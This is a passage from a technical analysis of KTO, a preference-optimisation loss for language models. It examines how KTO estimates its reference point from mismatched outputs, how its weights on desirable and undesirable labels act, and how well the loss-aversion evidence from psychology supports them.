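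All four weightings push hardest on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. A value function whose slope is greatest for the worst mistakes is concave throughout, so the experiment compared four concave value functions and no S-shaped one. For the clipped line, the weight is

$$\mathrm{clip}(0.5-0.2z,\ 0.01,\ 1)$$

where $z$ is the scaled margin between the preferred and the dispreferred image. The weight stays at its maximum of 1 for any pair with a margin below −2.5, falls steadily from there, and remains at 0.01 once the margin passes 2.45. It never reaches zero, so every pair keeps contributing a little.

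That small permanent weight improved the results, but a larger one harmed them. Li and colleagues argue that image models need long, steady training to refine details, and that DPO's updates shrink too soon. They also had the reference model slowly follow the policy during training, which worked better than keeping it frozen, but having it follow quickly did worse. Their reasons concern how image models learn and would apply equally to preferences from a machine.

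### What would separate the two explanations

Ethayarajh and colleagues can answer that they never claimed one HALO was best everywhere, only that the best loss depends on which built-in assumptions suit the setting. This is reasonable practical advice, but it defends the theory only if they can tell in advance which assumptions suit which setting. The clearest rule they offer is to use DPO when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when they contain a lot of both. That rule is testable, but it is based on label quality, so one could give the same advice about a classifier with a bounded loss.

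A decisive experiment would need curves for which the two explanations predict different results. One is the power curve from prospect theory, which has the human shape but no ceiling or floor. It would need a short straight section around zero to avoid the infinite slope there. Another is a ramp, a straight line with flat ends, which has a ceiling and a floor but no curvature. The experiment would also include the standard logistic curve and the log-sigmoid. All four would need the same reference point, with the learning rate and scale tuned separately for each.

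The researchers should also vary the labels. One set could come from people and another from software tests, where the correct label is known. They would then flip a chosen share of the labels in each set, from none to perhaps 30%. If resistance to outliers explains KTO's success, the ramp should do about as well as the logistic curve, and both should beat the log-sigmoid by more as the share of flipped labels grows, whether the labels came from people or software. If human value explains it, the power curve should do well with people's labels, and curves with the human shape should keep their lead when no labels are flipped but lose it when the labels come from software.

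The tests would have to be much larger than those in the 2024 ablations. An 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two models that score near 50% requires about 2,450 test problems per model, if their results are treated as independent.

A more demanding test would first measure each rater's value function. Researchers could ask raters to choose between a certain answer of middling quality and a gamble between a very good and a very bad one, fit a curve to each rater's choices, and train one model per rater with that curve. The psychological account implies that people should prefer the model trained with their own curve to one trained with somebody else's, while the classifier account gives no reason to expect this.

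## The reference point and its estimate

In theory, KTO's reference point for a prompt is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the average implied reward of the answers the policy would now give to that prompt. To calculate it, the policy would have to write new answers at every training step, which is much slower than scoring existing text. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore use an estimate based on outputs already in the training data. This estimate takes little compute, but it measures something other than the KL divergence.

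### Shifting the outputs by one

Training software processes examples in microbatches, groups small enough to fit in a processor's memory. KTO pairs each prompt in a microbatch with the next prompt's output, and the last prompt with the first output. It calculates the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for each mismatched pair, averages the results, and replaces a negative average with zero:

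$$\hat z_0=\max\left(0,\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

(The published formula adds up $m-1$ pairs but divides by $m$, apparently an indexing slip.) All the examples in the microbatch share the result. Here are two invented microbatches of four:

| Microbatch | Log-ratios of the mismatched pairs (nats) | Average | Reference point |
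|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, 1, −2, 0.5 | −0.875 | 0 |
| B | 2, 5, −1, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At β = 0.1, the reference point in microbatch B lowers every example's score $\beta z$ by 0.25. A desirable output with an implied reward of 2 nats is a gain of 2 nats in microbatch A, with a loss value of 0.45. In microbatch B, the same output falls 0.5 nats short of the reference point and has a loss value of 0.51. Whether an output counts as a gain can therefore depend on which other examples share its microbatch.

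### One prompt or many

The first draft of the KTO paper averaged the reference point over both prompts and outputs. The later version defines a separate reference point for each prompt, which makes the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancel. But the estimate still combines different prompts, so the term doesn't cancel in what KTO computes.

Averaging the reference point across prompts can change which outputs count as gains. Suppose training has moved the policy by 2 nats on a cookery question and by 20 nats on a coding question, so the shared reference point is 11 nats. A coding answer with an implied reward of 15 nats is 5 nats below its own prompt's reference point but 4 nats above the shared one.

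The choice also affects Ethayarajh and colleagues' argument that preferences between answers don't determine how much people value each one. Answers with rewards of 11 and 10 have different values from answers with rewards of 1 and 0 only if the reference point stays fixed, an assumption that the later version of the paper makes explicit. If the reference point is the average reward for the same prompt, as in KTO's own definition, it rises by 10 too. With two equally likely answers and β = 1, the values are then 0.62 and 0.38 in both cases. A reference point shared between prompts restores some of the difference, because adding 10 to the rewards for one prompt in a batch of four raises the shared average by only 2.5. The argument therefore fits KTO's rough estimate better than its definition.

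### Why the average can be negative

A KL divergence is never negative, so an ordinary estimate of one should rarely need correcting to zero. KTO's average often may, because its outputs don't come from the policy. If they come from some other distribution μ, the expected log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

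Adding and subtracting $\log\mu(y\mid x)$ inside the brackets shows this. The result is positive if the policy predicts outputs from $\mu$ better than the reference model does, and negative if it predicts them worse. It equals the KL divergence that defines KTO's reference point when $\mu$ is the policy.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the policy gives them 80% and 20%. The true divergence is 0.19 nats. If the data contain the two answers equally often, the expected log-ratio is −0.22, which KTO would replace with zero. If the first answer makes up 90% of the data, the expected log-ratio is 0.33, well above the true value. The expected log-ratio is positive only when the first answer makes up more than about 66% of the data.

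With mismatched pairs, μ is the distribution of outputs in the dataset, regardless of their prompts. For example, a question about tax might be paired with a recipe for lasagne. Both models give that recipe a very low probability as an answer, and the log-ratio shows which model's probability is higher. So the estimate mostly reflects changes that don't depend on the prompt, such as a general shift towards or away from the style of the dataset.

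This weakens the intuition that the reference point offsets blunt increases in reward. Suppose training makes the policy open 99% of its answers with a friendly phrase that the reference model would use 0.7% of the time, and changes nothing else. The log-ratio rises by 5 nats for an answer with the phrase and falls by 4.6 nats for an answer without it. The true KL divergence is 4.9 nats, so if it were the reference point, it would cancel almost all of a desirable output's gain from the phrase. But if only one in four of the mismatched outputs contains the phrase, their average log-ratio is −2.2 and the estimate is zero, so none of the 5-nat gain is cancelled.

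Ethayarajh and colleagues say that replacing negative averages with zero gives the estimator a positive bias and a lower variance. This is true compared with the same average without the replacement. Compared with the KL divergence, the estimator can be biased in either direction, and they acknowledge elsewhere that the estimate may be too low.

### Why the outputs are mismatched

KTO could instead average the implied rewards of the labelled outputs with their own prompts, which it has to calculate anyway. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid this because people often chose those outputs as clear examples of good or bad answers, so their rewards are unusually high or low. The mismatched pairs require an additional forward pass, which scores them without updating the model.

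KTO needs at least two examples per microbatch so that it can pair each prompt with another example's output. With only one example, the prompt would be matched with its own output, and the reference point would equal that output's implied reward whenever the reward was positive. A desirable output would then stay at a margin of zero however likely it became, and KTO would keep pushing its probability up at full strength.

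Larger microbatches make the estimate less noisy. The table shows the noise in the average and the bias from replacing negative averages with zero. It assumes that the log-ratios of mismatched pairs are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 nats, and that their averages are roughly normally distributed.

| Examples per microbatch | Standard deviation of the average (nats) | Average reference point after the replacement (nats) |
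|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Engineers often add up the gradients from several microbatches before updating the model. This increases the effective batch size but doesn't improve the estimate of the reference point, because KTO makes a new estimate for each microbatch. The random errors partly cancel when the gradients are added, but the upward bias remains. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per microbatch and warns that a large effective batch can't make up for a poor KL estimate.

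At β = 0.1, a bias of 0.8 nats shifts the score by only 0.08, which is negligible. The errors could be more serious for long outputs, because their log-ratios are sums over many tokens. A standard deviation of 40 nats instead of 4 would multiply every figure in the last two columns by ten.

### Effects on good and bad outputs

KTO does not backpropagate through the reference point, so an error in the estimate affects training only by changing where examples fall on the sigmoid curve. The table gives the gradient factor $\sigma(\beta z)(1-\sigma(\beta z))$ at β = 0.1. This factor is the same for desirable and undesirable outputs when both weights are 1.

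| Implied reward (nats) | Reference point 0 | Reference point 2.5 | Reference point 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.197 |
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.045 |

When training goes well, most desirable outputs end up near the top row and most undesirable ones near the bottom. Raising the reference point from 0 to 10 nats then strengthens the push on desirable outputs and weakens the push on undesirable ones. With the reference point at 0, a desirable output at 20 nats and an undesirable one at −20 get the same push. With it at 10, the desirable output gets more than four times the push of the undesirable one. A high reference point thus acts like an unintended extra weight on the desirable label.

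The effect is reversed for examples that the policy still gets wrong. A desirable output at −20 nats loses more than half of its influence, while an undesirable output at 20 nats gains exactly as much as a well-learned desirable one at the same reward. Reducing the desirable output's influence helps if it is mislabeled, but if the label is right, KTO stops learning from it sooner.

Setting negative averages to zero matters most when training lowers the probability of both good and bad outputs. In the earlier example, the implied rewards were −10 nats for the good answer and −30 for the bad one. A reference point of zero gives gradient factors of 0.197 and 0.045, while BCO's offset of −20 nats gives 0.197 for both.

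### When zero is good enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues say that in one common case, engineers can set $z_0$ to zero instead of estimating it. The model must first have had supervised fine-tuning on the same outputs that KTO treats as desirable, and this fine-tuned model must serve as the reference model. Because the model has already learned the desirable outputs, KTO mostly takes probability from undesirable outputs and spreads it across all others.

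The arithmetic supports them if training affects only those outputs. Removing outputs with a total probability of $\varepsilon$ and scaling up all the others by the same factor produces a KL divergence of $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$, which is about 0.01 nats when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. The undesirable answers in a dataset usually have a total probability far below 1%. But training a network to avoid them will also change how it writes other answers, so the true divergence may be larger.

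Mismatched pairs may not reveal such a change. If the policy learns to avoid the undesirable outputs after any prompt, the average log-ratio falls and the estimate goes to zero, however much the policy's own answers have changed. An estimate that stays at zero throughout training is therefore not proof of a bug or evidence that the policy has hardly changed.

Ethayarajh and colleagues consider the reference-point estimate necessary when there was no prior supervised fine-tuning, or when the fine-tuning data were not part of the KTO data. The second condition applies to the Zephyr ablation, in which fixing the reference point at zero lowered scores, because Zephyr's supervised training used a different dataset.

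Hugging Face's library offers a loss without a KL term, apo_zero_unpaired, which has the same form as KTO with a reference point of zero. Hugging Face recommends it when the desirable outputs are better than what the model would write by default, so that training should make the model more likely to write them. Ethayarajh and colleagues have in mind a model that has already been fine-tuned on those outputs, for which the estimate would be near zero anyway. The default answers of such a model should already resemble the desirable outputs. Either condition can hold without the other.

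### The estimate in software

Hugging Face's default KTO loss follows the published method, pairing each prompt with another example's output from the same batch. The software requires more than one example per device and reads the data in sequence to keep the mismatched pairs stable. It logs the estimate as "kl", which the manual describes as the average estimated KL divergence. The manual doesn't mention setting negative averages to zero. Because the logged figure comes from mismatched outputs, sampling answers from the policy would measure more directly how far it has drifted.

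*Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a copy of the HALOs library kept by KTO co-author Niklas Muennighoff, uses a "dummy" KTO to show newcomers how to add their own losses. The dummy is easy to mistake for the real KTO but, according to the code comments, isn't the actual method. It uses matched outputs and gives each label its own reference point, comparing desirable outputs with the average desirable output and undesirable outputs with the average undesirable one. It again sets negative averages to zero.

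This small change removes saturation only for desirable outputs. If they all rise to 20 nats, their reference point also rises to 20, and KTO keeps pushing them at full strength. But if all undesirable outputs fall to −20 nats, their reference point stays at zero and the push weakens as usual. Copying the example into a real project would therefore produce a noticeably different method.

In *Verify the correctness of implementation of KTO*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user who was unsure how to calculate the log-ratios in the KL term had tried two versions and asked what to change. One version compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position and summed the divergences. The other used only the tokens that appeared in the output, as KTO does.

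The version that compares every possible token is never negative. It would also be a proper estimate of the KL divergence if the policy had generated the preceding text, but in KTO that text comes from the dataset. If each answer in the two-answer example is a single token, comparing all tokens gives the exact divergence of 0.19 nats, while using only the token in the data gives either 0.47 or −0.92.

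Despite this advantage, Ethayarajh and colleagues found it important to use only the actual tokens when they added a KL penalty to offline PPO. They suspect that the models' probabilities for the other tokens are poorly calibrated. This finding may not carry over to KTO, which uses the KL estimate as a reference point rather than a penalty.

### A batch mean for diffusion language models

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Un-Paired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mismatched pairs with a simpler baseline. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. Calculating the exact probability of a finished text is impractical, so the paper approximates its logarithm by masking the text at random several times and measuring how well the model restores it. The implied reward is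 then the difference between the policy's approximation and the reference model's.

Their reference point is the average of these implied rewards over the labelled outputs in the batch. It uses matched outputs, requires no extra computation and can be negative. When a batch contains equal numbers of desirable and undesirable outputs, this average equals the midpoint BCO uses.

They tested it on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which an automatic judge preferred the trained model to the original, counting each tie as half a win.

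| β | Learning rate | Reference point zero | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 55.5 | 64.8 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-6}$ | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| 0.2 | $10^{-6}$ | 57.4 | 64.7 |

The result of 65.9 has a 90% interval of about ±2 points. If the others are similarly precise, even the smallest gain, of 5.3 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain appears in three separate settings, which makes this better evidence than the Zephyr ablation that a reference point matters. But Jindal and colleagues compared the batch mean only with zero, not with KTO's estimate, so the experiment can't show which of the two is better.

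They justify the batch mean with an argument about variance. The random masking adds noise to every implied reward. Write $v$ for the variance of that noise, $c$ for the covariance between the noise in two different examples, and $m$ for the batch size. With a fixed baseline such as zero, the noise in each margin has variance $v$. With the batch mean it has variance

$$\frac{m-1}{m}\,(v-c)$$

Jindal and colleagues prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch gives a lower variance. But they used batches of eight and did not share random masks between examples, so $c$ should be close to zero and the variance falls by only an eighth. Such a small reduction seems unlikely to have raised the win rate by 5 to 9 points.

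The proof also doesn't establish where the reference point should be. Adding any constant to the batch mean leaves the variance unchanged, so the batch mean plus 1,000 nats would be just as good by this standard, although it would put every example on the flat part of the curve. An ordinary language model can calculate its log-probabilities exactly, so there is no masking noise to reduce and the argument doesn't apply.

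Jindal and colleagues also argue, more plausibly, that subtracting the batch mean keeps the margins near the steep part of the curve, so fewer examples saturate. Ethayarajh and colleagues say $z_0$ serves the same purpose.

A drawback of the batch mean is that it favours whichever label is more common. Suppose desirable outputs have rewards of 20 nats and undesirable ones −20. In a batch with six desirable outputs and two undesirable ones, the mean is 10 nats, which gives margins of 10 and −30. At β = 0.1, the loss then pushes less than a quarter as hard on each undesirable output as on each desirable one. With the proportions reversed, the desirable outputs get the weaker push. This partly undoes any extra weight an engineer gives to the rarer label. An estimate from mismatched pairs should be less sensitive to the mix of labels, because the mismatch removes the part of each reward that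 depends on the prompt.

### Are people's reference points biased in the same way?

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend their estimate on psychological grounds too. People don't know the full range of answers a model might give, so their own reference points must also be biased. The researchers cite the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973 as the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone rating chatbot answers would give too much weight to those they had rated recently, even if they were unrelated to the current prompt.

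Recent answers quite plausibly affect a rater's standards. An average answer probably looks better after ten bad ones than after ten good ones. But this would justify KTO's estimate only if the rater's bias resembled the estimate's, and in several respects it doesn't.

The same person has not usually rated all the outputs in a microbatch recently, because a dataset such as OpenAssistant combines the work of many volunteers, and its examples may not be kept in order by rater and time. KTO also scores each neighbouring output as an answer to the wrong prompt, whereas a person would remember a good lasagne recipe as a good answer to a question about lasagne, not as a poor answer to a question about tax.

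The availability heuristic would be a better argument for the batch mean. Raters remember the answers they have just labelled, with their proper prompts, and they recall striking examples especially easily. Ethayarajh and colleagues exclude matched outputs because so many of them are striking. Their rule for negative averages, which keeps KTO's reference point from falling below zero, has no obvious psychological counterpart either, since people's expectations can fall below where they started.

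Researchers could test the defence on data that record who rated each output and when. They would train one model with reference points averaged over the last few outputs each rater saw, and another with reference points averaged over the same number of randomly chosen outputs. If raters' standards follow their recent experience, the first model should predict their labels better. If the reference point only needs to keep examples off the flat parts of the curve, the two models should do about equally well, provided their reference points are similar in size.

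The simpler defence of the estimate is that it doesn't have to be accurate. At β = 0.1, an output's gradient factor falls by half only at about 18 nats from the reference point, so an error of 2 or 3 nats does little harm, whether or not people make the same mistake.

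## The weights on desirable and undesirable outputs

KTO applies the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ according to whether an output is labeled desirable or undesirable, whereas prospect theory applies its loss-aversion coefficient to any outcome below the reference point. KTO's weights mostly serve to correct an imbalance between the two labels in the data, so an engineer who sets $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$ is not necessarily training a model for loss-averse users.

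### Sign and label

Suppose the reference point is 12 nats and a desirable output has an implied reward of 2 nats. Training has made this output more likely, but by less than the policy's typical answers, so its margin is −10 nats and it counts as a loss. At β = 0.1, its gradient factor is 0.197. A loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 would raise that to 0.442. In KTO, setting $\lambda_U$ to 2.25 doesn't affect this output, because it is labeled desirable. Setting $\lambda_D$ to 2.25 would increase its gradient, but would equally increase the gradient of a desirable output 10 nats above the reference point.

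The table shows which examples would get a weight of 2.25 under three schemes. KTO's column assumes that $\lambda_D$ is 1 and $\lambda_U$ is 2.25.

| Output | Margin (nats) | KTO | Extra weight below the reference point | Extra weight on bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | +10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Desirable | −10 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Undesirable | +10 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Undesirable | −10 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1 |

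Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that weighting by label and weighting by sign coincide once training has separated the two kinds of output. Desirable outputs then have positive margins and undesirable ones have negative margins, so only the first and last rows of the table apply. In those rows, KTO's weights match those in the next column.

But separating desirable from undesirable outputs is not enough, because the reference point must also lie between them. If training has lowered the implied rewards of desirable outputs to −10 nats and those of undesirable outputs to −30, the two groups are 20 nats apart, but both are below KTO's reference point, which cannot be negative. Every desirable output is then a loss but gets the weight meant for gains. The argument also doesn't cover early training, when all margins are close to zero, or the hard and mislabelled examples that stay on the wrong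 side.

The last column of the table shows a different problem. In KTO's value function, an undesirable output becomes more valuable as its probability falls. Its value is $0.73\lambda_U$ at 10 nats below the reference point, compared with $0.5\lambda_U$ at the reference point, so the low probability counts as a success. A bad outcome for KTO is a desirable output that has become too unlikely or an undesirable one that has become too likely. If loss aversion means giving bad outcomes more weight, the extra weight should go to the two middle rows, and no example would get it once training has separated the desirable outputs from the undesirable ones.

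Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weights that depend on the margin, but leave them to future work. If losses had a coefficient of 2.25, the slope of the value curve at the reference point would jump from 0.25 on the gain side to 0.56 on the loss side. DPO's curve is also steeper for losses, but its slope changes continuously. The coefficient would mostly affect examples near the reference point. For a desirable output at −60 nats, the gradient factor would rise only from 0.0025 to 0.0056, so the example would still have little effect on training.

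The clipped line in the 2026 *Linear-DPO* paper already gives a weight that depends on the margin, though its purpose is not to model loss aversion.

### Correcting for imbalance

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights according to how many examples of each kind the data contain. With $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, they keep one weight at 1 and adjust the other so that

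$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U}\le\frac32$$

With equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples and $\lambda_U$ at 1, the rule gives a $\lambda_D$ between 1 and 1.5. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. With ten desirable examples for every undesirable one, $\lambda_D$ stays at 1 and $\lambda_U$ should be between about 6.7 and 10. The first draft of the KTO paper set the upper limit at 4/3 instead of 3/2.

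The fraction in the rule is the effective ratio of desirable to undesirable examples. At the start of training, every example has the same loss before weighting, so the effective ratio is also the ratio of the two groups' total losses. Statisticians often make a similar correction when training a classifier to detect something rare.

Loss aversion doesn't depend on whether losses are rare or common, so a $\lambda_D$ of 13.33 in a dataset with few desirable outputs doesn't describe a user who cares 13 times as much about gains as about losses. Any psychological meaning the weights have must be in the effective ratio. The recommended range for that ratio starts at 1, but loss aversion would require a value below 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues note in their first draft that their interval implies more sensitivity to gains than to losses, unlike prospect theory.

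*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tested the correction by removing increasing proportions of the desirable outputs from Llama 7B's training data while keeping all the undesirable ones. In the most extreme case, it removed 90% and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, which gives an effective ratio of 4 to 3. The resulting model still beat the one trained with DPO, although KTO had only 55% as many outputs to learn from. Since 90% of the undesirable outputs no longer had a preferred counterpart, this result is good evidence that KTO doesn't depend on pairs. Removing undesirable outputs instead produced a similar trend.

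DPO was a weak baseline in this test because it barely improved on supervised fine-tuning for models of this size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Doing so would require training on the same reduced data with both weights set to 1.

A large weight corrects the imbalance only on average. With random sampling from data with a 1:10 ratio of desirable to undesirable outputs, about 47% of batches of 8 contain no desirable output, and an update from such a batch only lowers probabilities. Larger batches make the correction more reliable, since the proportion falls to about 5% with batches of 32. A large weight also magnifies labelling errors in the rarer group. With $\lambda_D$ at 13.33, a bad answer mislabelled as desirable counts as much as about 13 correctly labelled undesirable ones.

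The best effective ratio of desirable to undesirable outputs varied between datasets. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed data from SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, a ratio of 4 to 3 worked best, whichever label was in the minority. On UltraFeedback, 1 to 1 worked best. The first three datasets record people's preferences, while UltraFeedback's come from an AI model. So extra weight on desirable outputs helped with the human data, even though loss aversion would predict the reverse.

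### Results for different weights

In the Zephyr experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained models with five values of $\lambda_D$, keeping $\lambda_U$ at 1. Each UltraFeedback pair has one desirable and one undesirable output, so the effective ratio here equals $\lambda_D$. The second column gives the weight of an undesirable output relative to a desirable one, which is the nearest equivalent of a loss-aversion coefficient.

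| $\lambda_D$ | Relative weight of undesirable outputs | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH (reasoning tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights gave the best score on both benchmarks. A $\lambda_D$ of 0.5, the setting closest to the 1992 estimate of 2.25, gave the lowest BBH score, 22 points below the best. The differences on GSM8K are less certain because the test probably had only 200 problems. The only drop from equal weights there that exceeds the 95% margin of error is the 10.5 points at $\lambda_D$ = 2, which exceeds it slightly.

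These results don't support the upper part of the recommended range. A $\lambda_D$ of 1.33 is inside it and 0.75 is outside, yet the two tied on GSM8K and 0.75 scored five points higher on BBH. The results do agree with the earlier finding that an effective ratio of 1 to 1 works best on UltraFeedback.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to gains matters more than loss aversion because a model can't improve just by moving away from bad outputs and has to move towards good ones. For example, a model can avoid one wrong answer to a maths problem by giving any of countless other wrong answers.

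The gradient formula suggests a more specific reason. Good and bad answers in a dataset share many features, such as fluent English and the usual answer format. At the start of training every margin is zero, so the net push on these shared features is proportional to $\lambda_D n_D-\lambda_U n_U$. With an effective ratio of 1, the pushes cancel and the model learns only from the differences between good and bad answers. The next table gives the net push as a share of the total weight, $\lambda_D n_D+\lambda_U n_U$.

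| Data and weights | Effective ratio | Net push on shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, $\lambda_D$ = 0.5 | 0.5 | −33% |
| Equal numbers, $\lambda_D$ = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal numbers, $\lambda_D$ = 2 | 2 | +33% |
| One desirable to ten undesirable, $\lambda_D$ = 1 | 0.1 | −82% |
| One desirable to ten undesirable, $\lambda_D$ = 13.33 | 1.33 | +14% |

A negative push makes the model less likely to write anything resembling the dataset, including its good answers, while a positive push acts like a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on all of the data. This would explain why an uncorrected imbalance is risky and why the recommended range starts at 1.

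It may also explain the BBH score of 30.5. Between $\lambda_D$ = 0.75 and 0.5, the score fell by 20 points on BBH but by only 5 on GSM8K. Such a large drop on one benchmark could mean the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, though the scores alone can't confirm this. The calculation also doesn't explain why a $\lambda_D$ of 1.33, which produces a mild positive push, lowered the BBH score by seven points.

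The balance also changes during training as the two groups move to different parts of the sigmoid curve. If desirable outputs reach a margin of 5 nats and undesirable ones reach −30, their gradient factors at β = 0.1 are 0.235 and 0.045. With equal weights, the push on each desirable output is then about five times as strong. This difference is much larger than the one between the two ends of the recommended range.

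Ethayarajh and colleagues make an exception for tasks where avoiding bad outputs matters most, such as preventing toxic answers, and suggest an effective ratio below 1 for them. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, setting $\lambda_D$ to 5 and $\lambda_U$ to 1 gives a ratio of one half. Undesirable outputs then have twice the total weight, although each desirable example is weighted five times as heavily as each undesirable one.

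This exception exists because some mistakes do more harm than others. A company might put avoiding toxic chatbot answers above almost everything else, even if its users weigh gains and losses equally. Developers of medical tests face a similar choice when missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. Giving undesirable outputs more weight also affects answers that people label differently. With $\lambda_D$ at 0.5 and $\lambda_U$ at 1, training favours an answer only if more than two-thirds of its labels are desirable.

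### How loss-averse are people?

The 1992 coefficient of 2.25 came from 25 students. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) has since collected 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, reported between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs correlated substantially with the size of the estimates. Some estimates lacked standard errors, which Brown and colleagues approximated or imputed.

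Two earlier meta-analyses found lower values, as Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) examined 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and estimated 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018) examined 17 studies of gambles with possible gains and losses and estimated 1.31.

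The choice of loss-aversion estimate affects how badly human-like weights seem to do in the Zephyr experiment. A coefficient of 1.955 corresponds to a $\lambda_D$ of 0.51, close to the setting with the very low BBH score. A coefficient of 1.31 corresponds to 0.76, almost the same as the setting that scored within two points of the best on both benchmarks. So even if one accepts the label weights as a stand-in for loss aversion, the experiment counts against a coefficient near 2 but not clearly against a smaller one.

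Other researchers doubt that a single coefficient exists. Yechiam (2018) argued that psychologists had over-interpreted much of the early evidence, and that loss aversion doesn't appear for small to moderate losses. This matters for chatbots because a disappointing answer is usually a minor loss.

How an experiment presents outcomes also seems to matter. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, describes work by Zeif and Yechiam (2022), who found loss aversion when they repeated the design of an earlier study by Mrkva and colleagues. But in five studies with 2,001 participants, where gains and losses appeared symmetrically and in random order, they found none for small amounts. This conflicts with Brown and colleagues' finding that study design made little difference, although a broad meta-analysis could miss the effect of a particular question order.

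People also differ in their attitudes to gains and losses. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) found this in two laboratory experiments with 1,524 participants, reported in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*. In one, 500 people said how many rows of blurry Greek text they would transcribe at various rates of pay. Some rates were fixed, such as $0.20 per row, while others were uncertain but had the same average, such as an even chance of $0.10 or $0.30. The researchers compared the answers to estimate each person's attitude to gains and losses. The other experiment measured these attitudes through exchange behaviour.

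In both experiments, about three-quarters of participants were loss-averse and one-quarter were gain-seeking (gains mattered more to them than equal losses). Campos-Mercade and colleagues also cite Chapman and colleagues, who put the average share of gain-seeking people in laboratory studies at 22% but found shares of up to 59% in the general population. Each person's attitude is fairly stable over time.

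Campos-Mercade and colleagues then changed what participants could expect to earn or receive. Loss-averse participants responded more strongly than gain-seeking ones, and in one experiment the gain-seeking group moved in the opposite direction. Analysing everyone together would have produced little or no support for the theory that expectations set people's reference points. When the researchers accounted for differences in loss aversion, they found strong support for the theory, though expectations didn't explain all of the behaviour.

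The result gives some psychological support to KTO's use of an expectation as the reference point, but less to its use of a single pair of weights to express loss aversion. A dataset contains labels from many raters, some probably loss-averse and some gain-seeking, but KTO applies the same $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to all of them. Weights based on the raters' average loss aversion may not produce the average of what would suit each rater, because people's responses aren't necessarily proportional to their loss aversion.

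Most evidence for loss aversion also comes from choices between options, while someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down is judging an answer they have already received. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, note that the evidence for loss aversion in people's feelings about outcomes is mixed, weaker than in their choices, and dependent on how researchers ask. If a thumbs-down is more like a report of a feeling than a choice, the human loss-aversion coefficient relevant to KTO could be close to 1. The good results with equal weights would then be compatible with human psychology, but the weights would no longer model loss aversion.

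Human loss aversion may not be the right comparison for the Zephyr experiment, because an AI model produced UltraFeedback's preferences. Marks and Vollberg asked language models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. When they chose between gambles and sure amounts, their loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so equal weights would be a reasonable match. But these were judgements about money, and the model that labelled UltraFeedback may judge text differently.

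The labels may already reflect loss aversion. Suppose an answer contains a useful explanation worth 1 to the reader and an error worth −0.7. A reader who weighs gains and losses equally values the answer at 0.3 and gives it a thumbs-up. A reader with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 values it at −0.4 and gives it a thumbs-down. If an engineer then sets $\lambda_U$ to twice $\lambda_D$ because people are loss-averse, the second reader's loss aversion counts twice, first in the label and then in its weight.

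## Perceived probability and the humanline variants

Liu and colleagues brought back probability weighting, which KTO had dropped, to explain why models usually improve more when they train online, on answers they have just written, than offline, on a fixed set of older answers. Online training is slower and less stable because the model has to keep writing new answers, which then need scoring.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common online method. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then uses the same clipping as PPO.

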